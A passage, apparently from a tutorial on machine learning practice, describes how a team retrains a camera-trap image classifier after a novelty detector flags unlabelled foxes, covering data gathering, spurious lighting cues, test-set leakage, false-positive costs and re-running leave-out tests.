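After deciding, the team needs more examples than the detector found. The 60 flagged images are the most unusual by the detector's measure, and the 40 it missed may look more like known animals. A classifier trained only on the 60 could learn to recognise strange-looking foxes and still label the others as dogs. The team should search for more pictures in other ways, such as checking all the images from the cameras and hours where foxes appeared.

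The new examples can also create a new gap. If every fox picture comes from a night camera, the classifier may learn to detect darkness instead of foxes, as in the tank example. Including some foxes by day and some dogs by night would separate the animal from the lighting. The old training set also needs to be searched for foxes, because someone may have labelled a fox "dog" when there was no better option.

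The team then retrains on the old and new images together, since training on foxes alone could make the classifier worse at cats and dogs. It sets aside some fox pictures for testing and keeps pictures from the same occasion together, so that frames of the same fox never end up in both the training and test sets. Besides accuracy on foxes, the team should check how often the classifier now labels dogs as "fox". Mislabeling 1% of 50,000 dogs would add 500 new errors, far more than the 100 fox errors the change was meant to fix.

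Finally, the team refits the detector to the new classifier, resets the threshold and repeats the corruption and leave-out tests. Using foxes for the leave-out test would require training another version without them, and the team already knows that they occur. Leaving out another animal, such as badgers, is more useful because it tests whether the system would notice the next animal that nobody had thought to include.
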